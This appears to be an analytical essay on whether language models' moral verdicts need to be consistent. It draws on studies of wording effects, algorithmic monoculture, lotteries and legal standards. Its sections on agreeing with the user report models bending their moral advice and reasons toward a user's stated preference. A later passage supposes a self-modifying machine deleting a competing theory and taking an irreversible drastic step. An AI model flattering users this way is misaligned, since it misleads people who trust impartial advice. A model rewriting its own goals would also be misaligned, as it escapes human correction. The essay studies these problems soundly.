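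| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs of the same question) | 8.3% |
| A surface detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| An added remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The viewpoint of the story | 24.3% |
| The order of the answer, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The format, with open-ended advice instead of a set list of verdicts | 55.0% |

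Changing surface details made no clear difference, since the models contradicted themselves about as often when nothing had changed. People share this failing. When psychologists repeated a dilemma about killing, about one person in seven changed sides. Dilemmas about killing are not closely comparable to quarrels between flatmates, but human inconsistency could probably justify this much random variation in the models.

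Most of the effect attributed to viewpoint may come from changes in vocabulary and in the question asked, not from who tells the story. The original posts were already in the first person. One rewritten version kept the first person but removed the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?", and it still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% when the story was told in the third person. A model that gives different verdicts because it distinguishes being at fault from being an asshole has not contradicted itself, since someone can be slightly at fault in a quarrel without being an asshole.

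Some of the changes were also minor. In 42% of the cases where rewriting a post changed the verdict, the old and new verdicts agreed on whether the narrator was to blame. For example, a verdict might shift from blaming only the narrator to blaming both people. Across all eleven rewrites, 12.4% of verdicts changed, so only about 7% switched between blaming and clearing the narrator.

The effect of instructions is harder to defend. Moving the same instructions into the system message, a separate field that developers use to set a model's task, changed 22.5% of verdicts. Asking for open-ended advice changed the most verdicts, but much of that change came from models declining to blame anyone. They blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, and in 9% when they simply gave advice. The 55% figure for open-ended advice is also less reliable than the others,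 because another model had to classify the advice and people who checked a sample agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

People's moral judgements also depend on how a question is presented. Philosophers, for example, answered differently when a question described deaths instead of survivors. Comparison with humans can therefore excuse some sensitivity to wording in language models, but it doesn't justify it, and the excuse is weak for designers who could have tested for it.

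The models also resembled people in that their verdicts changed most often in cases where those verdicts already conflicted, much as participants in the kidney experiment wavered most over close pairs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and changes in the instructions still altered 19.4% of their verdicts. The models that showed their reasoning did more checking in the cases where their verdicts were least stable, probably because hard cases prompted more checking, not because checking made the verdicts worse.

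### Agreeing with the user

A model may also change its answer to suit the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The last three were leading models in the first half of 2026, but companies have since released stronger ones, which may behave differently.

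In each conversation, a simulated user described a dilemma, gave a reason for acting and a reason against, and asked what to do. In some versions, the user also said early on which choice they favoured. Another model rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). The user's opinion moved the advice of GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average. It had no significant effect on Claude Opus 4.6. Some individual shifts were much larger, up to 1.5 points, enough to turn "definitely do it" into advice against.

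The models' reasons changed along with their advice. After users stated an opinion, the models were more likely to use language that justified it, such as telling the user they could go ahead with a clear conscience. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. It would be hard to notice in practice, because each user would receive a plausible argument. If one clinician told a model she was inclined to treat Ana and another said he was inclined to treat Ben, both might think an impartial adviser had agreed with them.

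A user's opinion is sometimes relevant, as in a choice of career, but the clinician's inclination does not weaken Ben's claim to treatment.

However, models don't simply side with the speaker. In one of the Reddit posts, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, such self-defence made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. The remark may be weak evidence about his attitude, but it doesn't change what he did to his girlfriend.

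People also bend moral principles to suit a conclusion, as the students in Uhlmann and colleagues' experiments seemed to do. But those students were defending conclusions they favoured themselves, while a sycophantic model defends whatever the user favours. Human advisers flatter people too, but Tennant and colleagues didn't test any, so their results can't show whether models do it more. Even if people turned out to be worse, that would be a poor excuse for models, because few patients would accept that the hospital made its choice to match what someone wanted to hear.

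When Tennant and colleagues swapped the order of the reasons for and against acting, the advice also changed sides in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The second reason tended to have more influence, but only when the user gave them in separate messages. The researchers didn't repeat each conversation to check how often the advice would change without the swap, so some of these reversals may have been random. Order affects people's verdicts too, so this is one of the failings that a comparison with humans could excuse.

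### Changes that follow the facts

A model can justifiably change its answer when the facts change. Tennant and colleagues tested whether models do so by having the user add a new consideration near the end of the conversation. In one case, a model advised a guest to expose a resort's unethical practices, and the guest replied that they had no internet connection and were leaving in two hours. In everyday dilemmas, relevant additions like this shifted the advice by as much as 0.66 points on average, about five times the largest average effect of the user's opinion. Remarks about the weather had no effect, so to that extent the models separated relevant considerations from irrelevant ones.

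Claude Opus 4.6 changed its judgements least in response to the user's opinion, but also least in response to new facts. In dilemmas about what an AI agent should do, a good new reason to act shifted its advice by only 0.15 points. This caution may be sensible when an AI agent is about to take a risk, but a test that only counted changes would reward the model for ignoring relevant facts. This is part of Stenseke and colleagues' complaint about consistency benchmarks.

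Researchers sometimes disagree about which changes are relevant. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on Contextual MoralChoice, their set of dilemmas about breaking moral rules. They added three kinds of context: the good that breaking the rule would do, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship with the person in need. For example, someone who wouldn't smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. To keep wording from affecting the results, Sauter and Schirmer averaged each model's answers over several forms of the question. Most of the additions made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

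Only the relationship clearly adds a new fact, and a classic utilitarian would deny that it matters in itself whose child is ill. The other two mostly draw attention to benefits or suffering that the case already implied. A person who hears a description of terrified screams may understand the suffering better, or may just be upset. So the shifts are partly a reasonable response to context and partly a response to emphasis.

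In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's choices shifted too, by 12 points for relationships, 11 for vivid suffering and 8 for stated benefits. Most models responded most strongly to stated benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original cases did not reliably shift in the same cases as people. These differences weaken the defence that a model is flexible in the way people are.

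Some researchers count a model's response to new facts as a contradiction. Nokhiz and colleagues tested three small models released between 2023 and 2025: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each of four scenarios and three moral frameworks, they wrote three prompts and compared each model's three responses in pairs. They report contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons, even within a single framework.

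The 78% is seven conflicting pairs out of nine, all from one scenario under one framework. In the scenario, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and the prompts appeal to duties. When one of a model's three responses conflicts with the other two, two of its three pairs conflict, so a single odd answer gives that model a rate of 67%. Across all scenarios and frameworks, the paper's figures add up to 19 conflicting pairs out of 108, or about 18%.

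Nokhiz and colleagues looked for conflicts by translating each response into logical formulas, with help from Google's Gemini models and human annotators. This can make vague prose precise, but it can also create conflicts. In the dementia scenario, one of Llama's responses made whether the choice was right depend on motives and consequences, and another on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. The researchers count these as inconsistent because the two conditions are not identical. But both could be true, and the second reads like a more detailed version of the first.

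The prompts were also less alike than the researchers intended. In a scenario about library funding, one utilitarian prompt includes the fact that people in rural areas have no other access to the internet, while another includes a prediction that busy branches will become overwhelmed and total use will fall. These are different facts about consequences, so a consistent utilitarian might answer the two prompts differently. A few of the conflicts look more genuine. According to one response, dismissing a remorseful employee might be the only right choice at a strict company, but according to another, a manager must always explore alternatives first. Still, the 78% is not a good estimate of how often models contradict themselves for no reason.

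### Steadier answers without better judgement

Training can make a model more consistent, but it may not improve the model's judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned moral framework and then compared them in pairs. The training rewarded the arguments it rated better. The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would help the model to judge well.

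| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Quarrels in which the model sided with the narrator, whichever person told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Requests for advice in which it accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables for which it picked the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training more than halved the effect of order but barely changed sycophancy. The model also sounded more certain, using "must" and "should" more often, and only 6% of its advice was indirect, down from 26%. The other measures are not evidence that its judgement improved, though users might reasonably infer this from its firmer tone.

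Picking the moral of a fable tests reading as well as ethics, so the fall in that score is only weak evidence that the model's judgement got worse. Larger models might also respond differently to the same training. Still, the result shows that consistency can improve without improving the other qualities people expect to come with it. For example, a system that always ranked patients alphabetically would pass the order test perfectly, even though alphabetical order has nothing to do with who needs treatment.

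Four worked examples, given to Gemma 4 without any training, reduced the order effect even further, to 2.1%. Its sycophancy fell to 26.8%, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. Measuring only one of these would give a misleading picture of the model.

Researchers have measured consistency more often than reasonableness. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 studies of moral competence in language models from 2020 to 2025 in *Beyond Verdicts*. Of these, 52 compared a model's verdicts with reference answers, often from crowdworkers or experts. Twenty-eight measured consistency across repeated or similar cases. Only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable, regardless of whether they matched a reference answer. A model that consistently agreed with a mistaken majority would do well on the first two measures.

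Removing every human bias from a model isn't obviously the right aim. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that the mental shortcuts behind these biases often serve people well, so designers first have to decide which ones to keep. For example, a reluctance to act might be useful in a model that often misjudges consequences, and that would be a reason to build it in whether or not people share it.

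### Advice that changes people's minds

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, found that an early version of ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice that still influenced people's judgements, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. People also underestimated how much it had affected them. If a model gives opposite advice to two people with the same question, and both follow it, one of them gets the worse answer, unless the two answers are equally good.

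*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies, with a total of 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. The advice didn't affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were among the hardest to change. Both papers concern older versions of ChatGPT, and people may have become more sceptical or more trusting since.

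These results are evidence that inconsistent advice from a model can do harm. They don't show that it is worse than inconsistent advice from a person, since a human expert who contradicts herself can mislead people in the same way. A cautious user could protect herself by asking the question twice, with the reasons in a different order and without mentioning her own opinion, but people who don't realise that the advice has influenced them have little reason to check it. Krügel and colleagues suggest teaching people how to use such tools well, and argue that telling them they are talking to a machine isn't enough.

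## Decisions that affect a whole society: what scale and shared errors change

Inconsistent advice reaches only the people who ask for it, but a system that ranks patients for a whole country affects everyone who needs treatment. People should probably expect more of such a system, and the number of patients is only part of the reason.

### Reach

Suppose a decision-maker would reverse 10% of its verdicts if it judged the same cases again. Language models came close to this rate when researchers repeated questions about everyday quarrels. At 10%, a clinician who makes 40 decisions a year would reverse 4 of them, and a national system that makes 2 million would reverse 200,000.

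But the system replaces many clinicians. If 50,000 clinicians each made 40 decisions a year and were as unreliable as the system, they would also reverse 200,000 decisions. Patients as a whole would be no better off with the clinicians, so comparing the system with a single clinician exaggerates the harm it does.

Scale matters more to how much effort designers should put into preventing reversals. If it costs $1 million to find and remove the cause, a hospital that did this for one clinician would pay $250,000 for each reversal it prevented in the first year, while the ministry would pay $5. The hospital could decline without blame, but the ministry would need a very good excuse. This is a reason to expect more of the system even if it makes no more mistakes than people do.

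Scale also makes consistent mistakes worse. Suppose the designers eliminate every reversal, but the system still underestimates how much the treatment helps patients with a certain disease. If it therefore ranks someone wrongly in 3% of its decisions, that is 60,000 wrong decisions a year, and running the same cases twice will not reveal any of them. Clinicians might make as many mistakes, but they would probably not all fail the same patients. Even a system that gave inconsistent decisions about these patients would treat some of them.

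### Correlated error

A correlated error is the same mistake made in many places because the decisions come from one system. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to five employers, each of which has a 0.2 probability of wrongly rejecting her. If they decide independently, the probability that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If they all use one system that gives her the same verdict each time, the probability is 0.2.

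| Out of 100,000 qualified applicants | Independent employers | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Applicants with no wrong rejections | 32,768 | 80,000 |
| Applicants whom all five employers reject | 32 | 20,000 |

The shared system makes no more mistakes, and its mistakes affect fewer people. It is worse only if rejecting one person five times does more than five times as much harm as rejecting them once. For jobs, that is very likely, because an applicant needs only one offer to earn a living. The same is true of a patient who could otherwise have sought treatment at another hospital.

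Human decision-makers aren't fully independent either, because they may share a prejudice. Suppose one group makes up a quarter of qualified applicants, and every employer wrongly rejects half of that group and a tenth of the other qualified applicants. The average error rate is still 0.2, but all five employers reject the same 780 or so applicants, nearly all of them from that group. That is about 24 times as many as with full independence, though still far fewer than with the shared system.

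Inconsistency could help here. If the shared system made its mistakes independently for each employer, so that one rejection didn't make another more likely, only 32 applicants would have no offers. This is a better argument for inconsistent machines than the argument from human inconsistency, because it explains why inconsistency would benefit the people affected. But it works only when people get several chances, so inconsistency would just make a ranking system unreliable if it decides only once whether Carla gets treatment.

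Some philosophers doubt that an isolated arbitrary rejection wrongs anyone. An employer that turns down a good applicant for a silly reason mainly harms its own business, and it has no duty to applicants to run that business well. An applicant rejected for her race has a separate and much stronger complaint. But when a silly reason shuts someone out of every job, the harm is great enough to need a justification, and a silly reason cannot provide one. On this view, stopping one system from deciding everywhere matters more than removing every arbitrary criterion. The argument is less convincing for public hospitals, which exist to serve patients and owe them reasons even for a single decision.

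Sharing a system can also lower the overall quality of decisions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rely on its own evaluators or on a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

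An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose only one of three candidates is good. A firm's own evaluators rank that candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. When either ranks someone else first, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or last. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Other firm uses its own evaluators | Other firm uses the algorithm |
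|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, each has a 40% chance, which is slightly worse than if both had kept their own evaluators. When the algorithm picks the wrong person for the first firm, the second firm has to take the next name on the same faulty list, whereas with separate evaluators it would have made a fresh judgement.

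Kleinberg and Raghavan identify two conditions under which this can happen. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each list's top candidate is still better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses second does better when its rival is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then however good the human evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm would make both firms worse off.

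But the loss may be small. In the example, it disappears once the algorithm is right more than 62.5% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of welfare in another model of hiring, and concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of that kind. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models. Total welfare can also stay high while the people whom every employer rejects get nothing.

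### Randomising on purpose

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that fairness often requires an element of chance when a machine-learning system allocates scarce goods. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's theory that someone has a claim to a good if fairness requires that she get it, and that she still has this claim when the good goes to someone else. If there isn't enough for everyone, a lottery at least gives each claimant a chance. People with stronger claims should have better chances, but their claims should not completely override weaker ones.

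The simplest method gives each person a chance equal to the strength of her claim divided by the total strength of all claims. If Ana's claim has strength 6 and Ben's has strength 4, Ana has a 60% chance of getting the treatment and Ben has a 40% chance. If there is more than one treatment, the hospital repeats the draw among the remaining patients. On Tuesday, Carla and Dev would have the same chances as Ana and Ben. Dev might win even though Ben lost, but Carla could not complain that the hospital had applied a different criterion to her.

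A lottery looks much worse when the claims are very unequal. Suppose one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the treatment and another has a 1% chance. The second patient would occasionally win, depriving the first of an almost certain cure. Jain and colleagues accept this objection, which they adapt from the philosopher Brad Hooker, and suggest a partial lottery. With 50 treatments for 200 patients, the hospital could treat the 25 patients with the strongest claims and hold a weighted lottery among the next 50 for the other 25 treatments.

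In one of their simulations, a lottery of this kind reduced the expected benefit by about 2%. When there were more than two decision-makers, the proportion of people whom all of them rejected also fell by more than 20%. The researchers then tried the method on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Because choosing the top quarter by predicted need was right only 63% of the time, the partial lottery reduced accuracy by just 0.8%.

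They also tested a lottery based on disagreement between models. They trained 11 versions of a model on different halves of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 selected. Everyone else's chance of a place depended on how many versions had selected them. With one type of model, this left about a third of the places to chance but lowered the success rate only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the loss may sometimes be illusory, because the predictions are so uncertain. A utilitarian could reply that some patients will die because of even a small expected loss. She would be right about that if the hospital had measured benefit correctly and nothing else mattered. People who accept Broome's theory think something else does matter. They can use the simulations to see how much benefit a lottery would lose, but the simulations don't give a utilitarian any reason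 to accept that loss.

The lotteries also have to be separate. Suppose three equally qualified people apply to five firms, and each firm has one interview to offer. If the firms share a system that breaks ties the same way every time, one person gets all five interviews and the other two get none. If each firm draws lots separately, each person has only about a 13% chance of getting none. Drawing lots once and sending every firm the result would be no better than the fixed tie-break.

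People with flexible jobs may be able to choose a favourable day for an appointment with the clinician, while others may not. This weakens the defence that her weekday habit works as a rough lottery, even though patients don't usually choose when they fall ill. Jain and colleagues similarly reject human inconsistency as a substitute for deliberate randomisation, because nothing ensures that its results match the strength of people's claims, and social biases often concentrate the bad results on marginalised groups.

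They do not want to randomise everything either. A criminal court has to decide whether each defendant did what the prosecution alleges, and this doesn't depend on how one defendant compares with another. The disparities between judges are therefore still a fault, even though they spread severe sentences among defendants.

### Legitimacy

A ministry that ranks every patient in the country exercises public power, so patients can ask both whether its criterion is good and what entitles the ministry to use it. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin named his demand for coherent principles "integrity" and tested it on what he called "checkerboard" laws. Suppose a country is divided over abortion, and its parliament bans abortion for women born in even-numbered years and permits it for those born in odd-numbered years.

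Most people would find such a law appalling, even though it gives each side part of what it wants and each should prefer it to complete defeat. Dworkin thought this was because the state would be treating some women according to a principle that it rejects in its treatment of others. A ministry that ranked patients by benefit on Mondays and by waiting time on Tuesdays would treat its patients in the same way.

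One objection is that democracies often make inconsistent decisions, because parties bargain and the laws they agree on may not fit any single principle. A coalition might rank kidney patients by benefit to satisfy one party and hip patients by waiting time to satisfy the other. Dworkin accepted arbitrary lines in some matters, such as zoning, but not in matters of principle. A defender of democracy could reply that a fair vote gives people a reason to accept even an incoherent law, especially when they disagree about principles and still need a decision.

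The reply is plausible, but it supports only incoherence that people voted for. If parliament openly adopts different criteria for kidneys and hips, the ranking system has some authority to apply them. If the system picked up a similar pattern from its training data, nobody agreed to it. The coalition could also compromise more coherently by giving benefit and waiting time equal weight for every patient. Neither party would get everything it wanted, but Carla and Ana would at least face the same rule.

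Baum and Slavkovik argue that if designers ask people what they prefer, somebody still has to make moral decisions about whom to ask, how to measure their views and how to combine them. An invented poll shows how much the method of combining views can matter.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Benefit | Waiting time | Lottery |
| 35% | Waiting time | Lottery | Benefit |
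| 25% | Lottery | Waiting time | Benefit |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the ministry will rank patients by benefit. In a run-off between the top two, supporters of the lottery will switch to waiting time, which will win 60% to 40%. Nobody can tell from the poll which voting method is fairer.

Baum and Slavkovik add that some decisions shouldn't depend on a poll, citing the economist Amartya Sen's idea that individuals should have the final say over certain matters. Someone who objects to nudity, for instance, may want her own phone to block it whatever other users think. Even in a shared system such as medical triage, there may be reasons to let a doctor's judgement override the result. That would bring back some inconsistency between hospitals, which the ministry would have to justify by the information that doctors have and the system lacks.

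Poll results can also serve different purposes. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) distinguishes three ways for an AI system to handle moral disagreement.

- A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle, and largely ignores the details of the disagreement.
- A compromise solution looks for a fair or acceptable outcome, and uses people's views as claims on the result.
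- An epistemic solution treats people's views as evidence about which answer is correct.

Suppose 60% of people favour ranking by benefit. If the ministry is seeking a compromise, the other 40% should probably get something, even if they are mistaken. If it treats the poll as evidence, it should give less weight to people who misunderstood the question, and it may decide that the minority has the better case. Robinson argues that moral disagreement is especially difficult because it isn't obvious which kind of solution it calls for, and that the choice is best framed in terms of moral risk. A system that switched between kinds of solution from day to day could be as arbitrary as the clinician, even if the poll results never changed.

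### Extreme options

For ordinary policies, it may not matter much whether a machine allows for moral disagreement. *Computer Says I Don't Know* uses data from 99 Dutch car commuters, each of whom judged 16 transport schemes. Every scheme raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. The researchers divided the commuters into three groups. About 14% cared mainly about tax, 22% cared most about travel time, and the other 65% wanted improvements in everything, especially safety.

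The groups disagreed a good deal. Of the 16 schemes, the one that cut tax and travel time but increased injuries and deaths ranked fifth for the group that cared most about time and thirteenth for the largest group. The researchers then imagined two AI systems that choose policies for the whole country. One uses a single set of weights for everybody, while the other evaluates each policy from each of the three groups' standpoints and weights the results by group size. The two systems chose differently in only 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies, or 1.7%.

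This result is reassuring for anyone worried about choosing the wrong moral outlook, but its scope is limited. Both systems add up weighted consequences, so neither could rule out on principle trading lives for shorter journeys. The differences also occurred where the two policies had nearly equal scores. No scheme could change the number of deaths by more than five a year, so none of the options was extreme.

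Theories that agree about ordinary options can disagree sharply about extreme ones. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) discusses the many details that consequentialists leave open or dispute, such as whether to maximise total or average well-being. The clinician can ignore this question because curing Ana raises both, but a machine that could influence the size of a country's population could not ignore it. If well-being is measured on a common scale, 10 million people at a level of 8 have a higher average than 20 million people at a level of 5, but a lower total (80 million compared with 100 million).

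Another dispute is whether people need to get what they want or only to feel that they have. The difference rarely matters in a hospital, because doctors usually make patients feel cured by curing them. It would matter a great deal if a machine could give people a convincing illusion of having what they want.

LessWrong's *Moral divergence*, a summary of the paper, reports that Shulman and his co-authors think it is a mistake to expect consequentialist machines to behave alike because human consequentialists mostly do. People make moral decisions largely from unconscious intuitions, then justify those decisions with a theory. A human utilitarian who would never deceive a whole country may be relying on an intuition that is not part of her theory. A machine built from the theory alone would lack that intuition unless its designers thought to include it. If this is right, the fact that people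 get by with incomplete or conflicting theories is weak evidence that a powerful machine could.

In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009), the same three researchers point out that work on moral machines often assumes that people will stay more powerful than the machines, test them in realistic conditions, supervise them as they improve step by step, and control their design. None of this is guaranteed for a superintelligence, a system that vastly outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. Yet human inconsistency is tolerable partly because such conditions hold. For example, a clinician can switch criteria fairly safely because a colleague can stop her.

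Shulman and colleagues also say that a machine able to alter its own design must not want to replace its goals. A machine that switches between theories might have trouble meeting this condition. The hospital manager, while following theory A, was willing to pay for a lock that would stop her later self from acting on theory B. A machine in her position could delete theory B. It would then stop switching and keep whichever theory it happened to be following that day.

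Irreversible options create a similar problem even without self-modification. Suppose a machine usually follows theories that forbid some drastic step, but each day has a 1% chance of following one that requires it. The chance that it takes the step within 100 days is about 63%, and returning to the theories that forbid the step would not undo it.

A machine that uses every theory in every decision can still take a drastic step because of one theory it considers very unlikely. Suppose it has a credence of 0.01 in a theory on which the step has a value of 1,000,000, and 0.99 in theories on which the value is −1,000. The step's expected value is then 10,000 − 990, or 9,010, which is positive only because of the unlikely theory. MacAskill and colleagues call this the problem of fanaticism. Designers could forbid irreversible steps unless every theory with a substantial credence permits them.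 This rule has a drawback, because waiting can also be irreversible, for instance when an epidemic is spreading. But designers could apply it consistently, and it would make the machine most cautious where its mistakes would be hardest to correct.

### What laws and developers require

Public officials already have to meet a standard of consistency. American courts can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency treated similar cases differently without an adequate explanation. English law is less demanding. The UK Supreme Court said in *Gallaher* (2018) that consistency is generally desirable but that equal treatment is not a separate principle of administrative law. English courts instead ask whether a decision was rational, and an unexplained difference between similar cases may suggest that it was not.

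This affects the premise that machines need not meet a moral standard that people do not meet. People who tolerate inconsistency in a friend don't usually tolerate it in a government office, and a national ranking system is much more like the office. Officials often fall short, as the disparities in asylum decisions show, but an unjustified disparity is legal grounds for complaint. If "standard" means what others may demand, holding the ranking system to officials' standard would already rule out the weekday habit.

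The European Union's AI Act uses the word "consistently" more narrowly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. A system that reliably applied a weekday rule could meet this requirement, although other parts of the Act, or laws against discrimination, might still create legal problems for its designers. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its original timetable applied most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare.

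Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave. It notes that all copies of a model generation have the same weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It also suggests that Claude imagine the whole range of people who might send a particular message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Answering this way amounts to choosing a policy, much as a ministry does, even when only one person is asking.

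Under the constitution, Claude should maintain calibrated uncertainty across ethical views rather than follow a single moral theory, while observing a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. This resembles a machine that weighs several theories but keeps fixed limits on extreme options. It is not a meta-rule in the strict sense, because nobody has specified the weights, and people would have to test the model to find out whether it weighs similar cases alike.

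OpenAI has also moved towards judgement in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, first published in May 2024. On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company announced that it had reorganised the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. Within its firm boundaries, OpenAI wants a model to serve what people value, and ordinarily to treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it.

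If a hospital gave its clinicians the same freedom, their judgements would vary, and a patient could ask for a second opinion. With a widely used model, the second opinion may come from another copy of the same model. If that copy agrees, the patient learns little about whether the first answer was right. If it disagrees, she has found an inconsistency but still needs someone to tell her which answer to follow.
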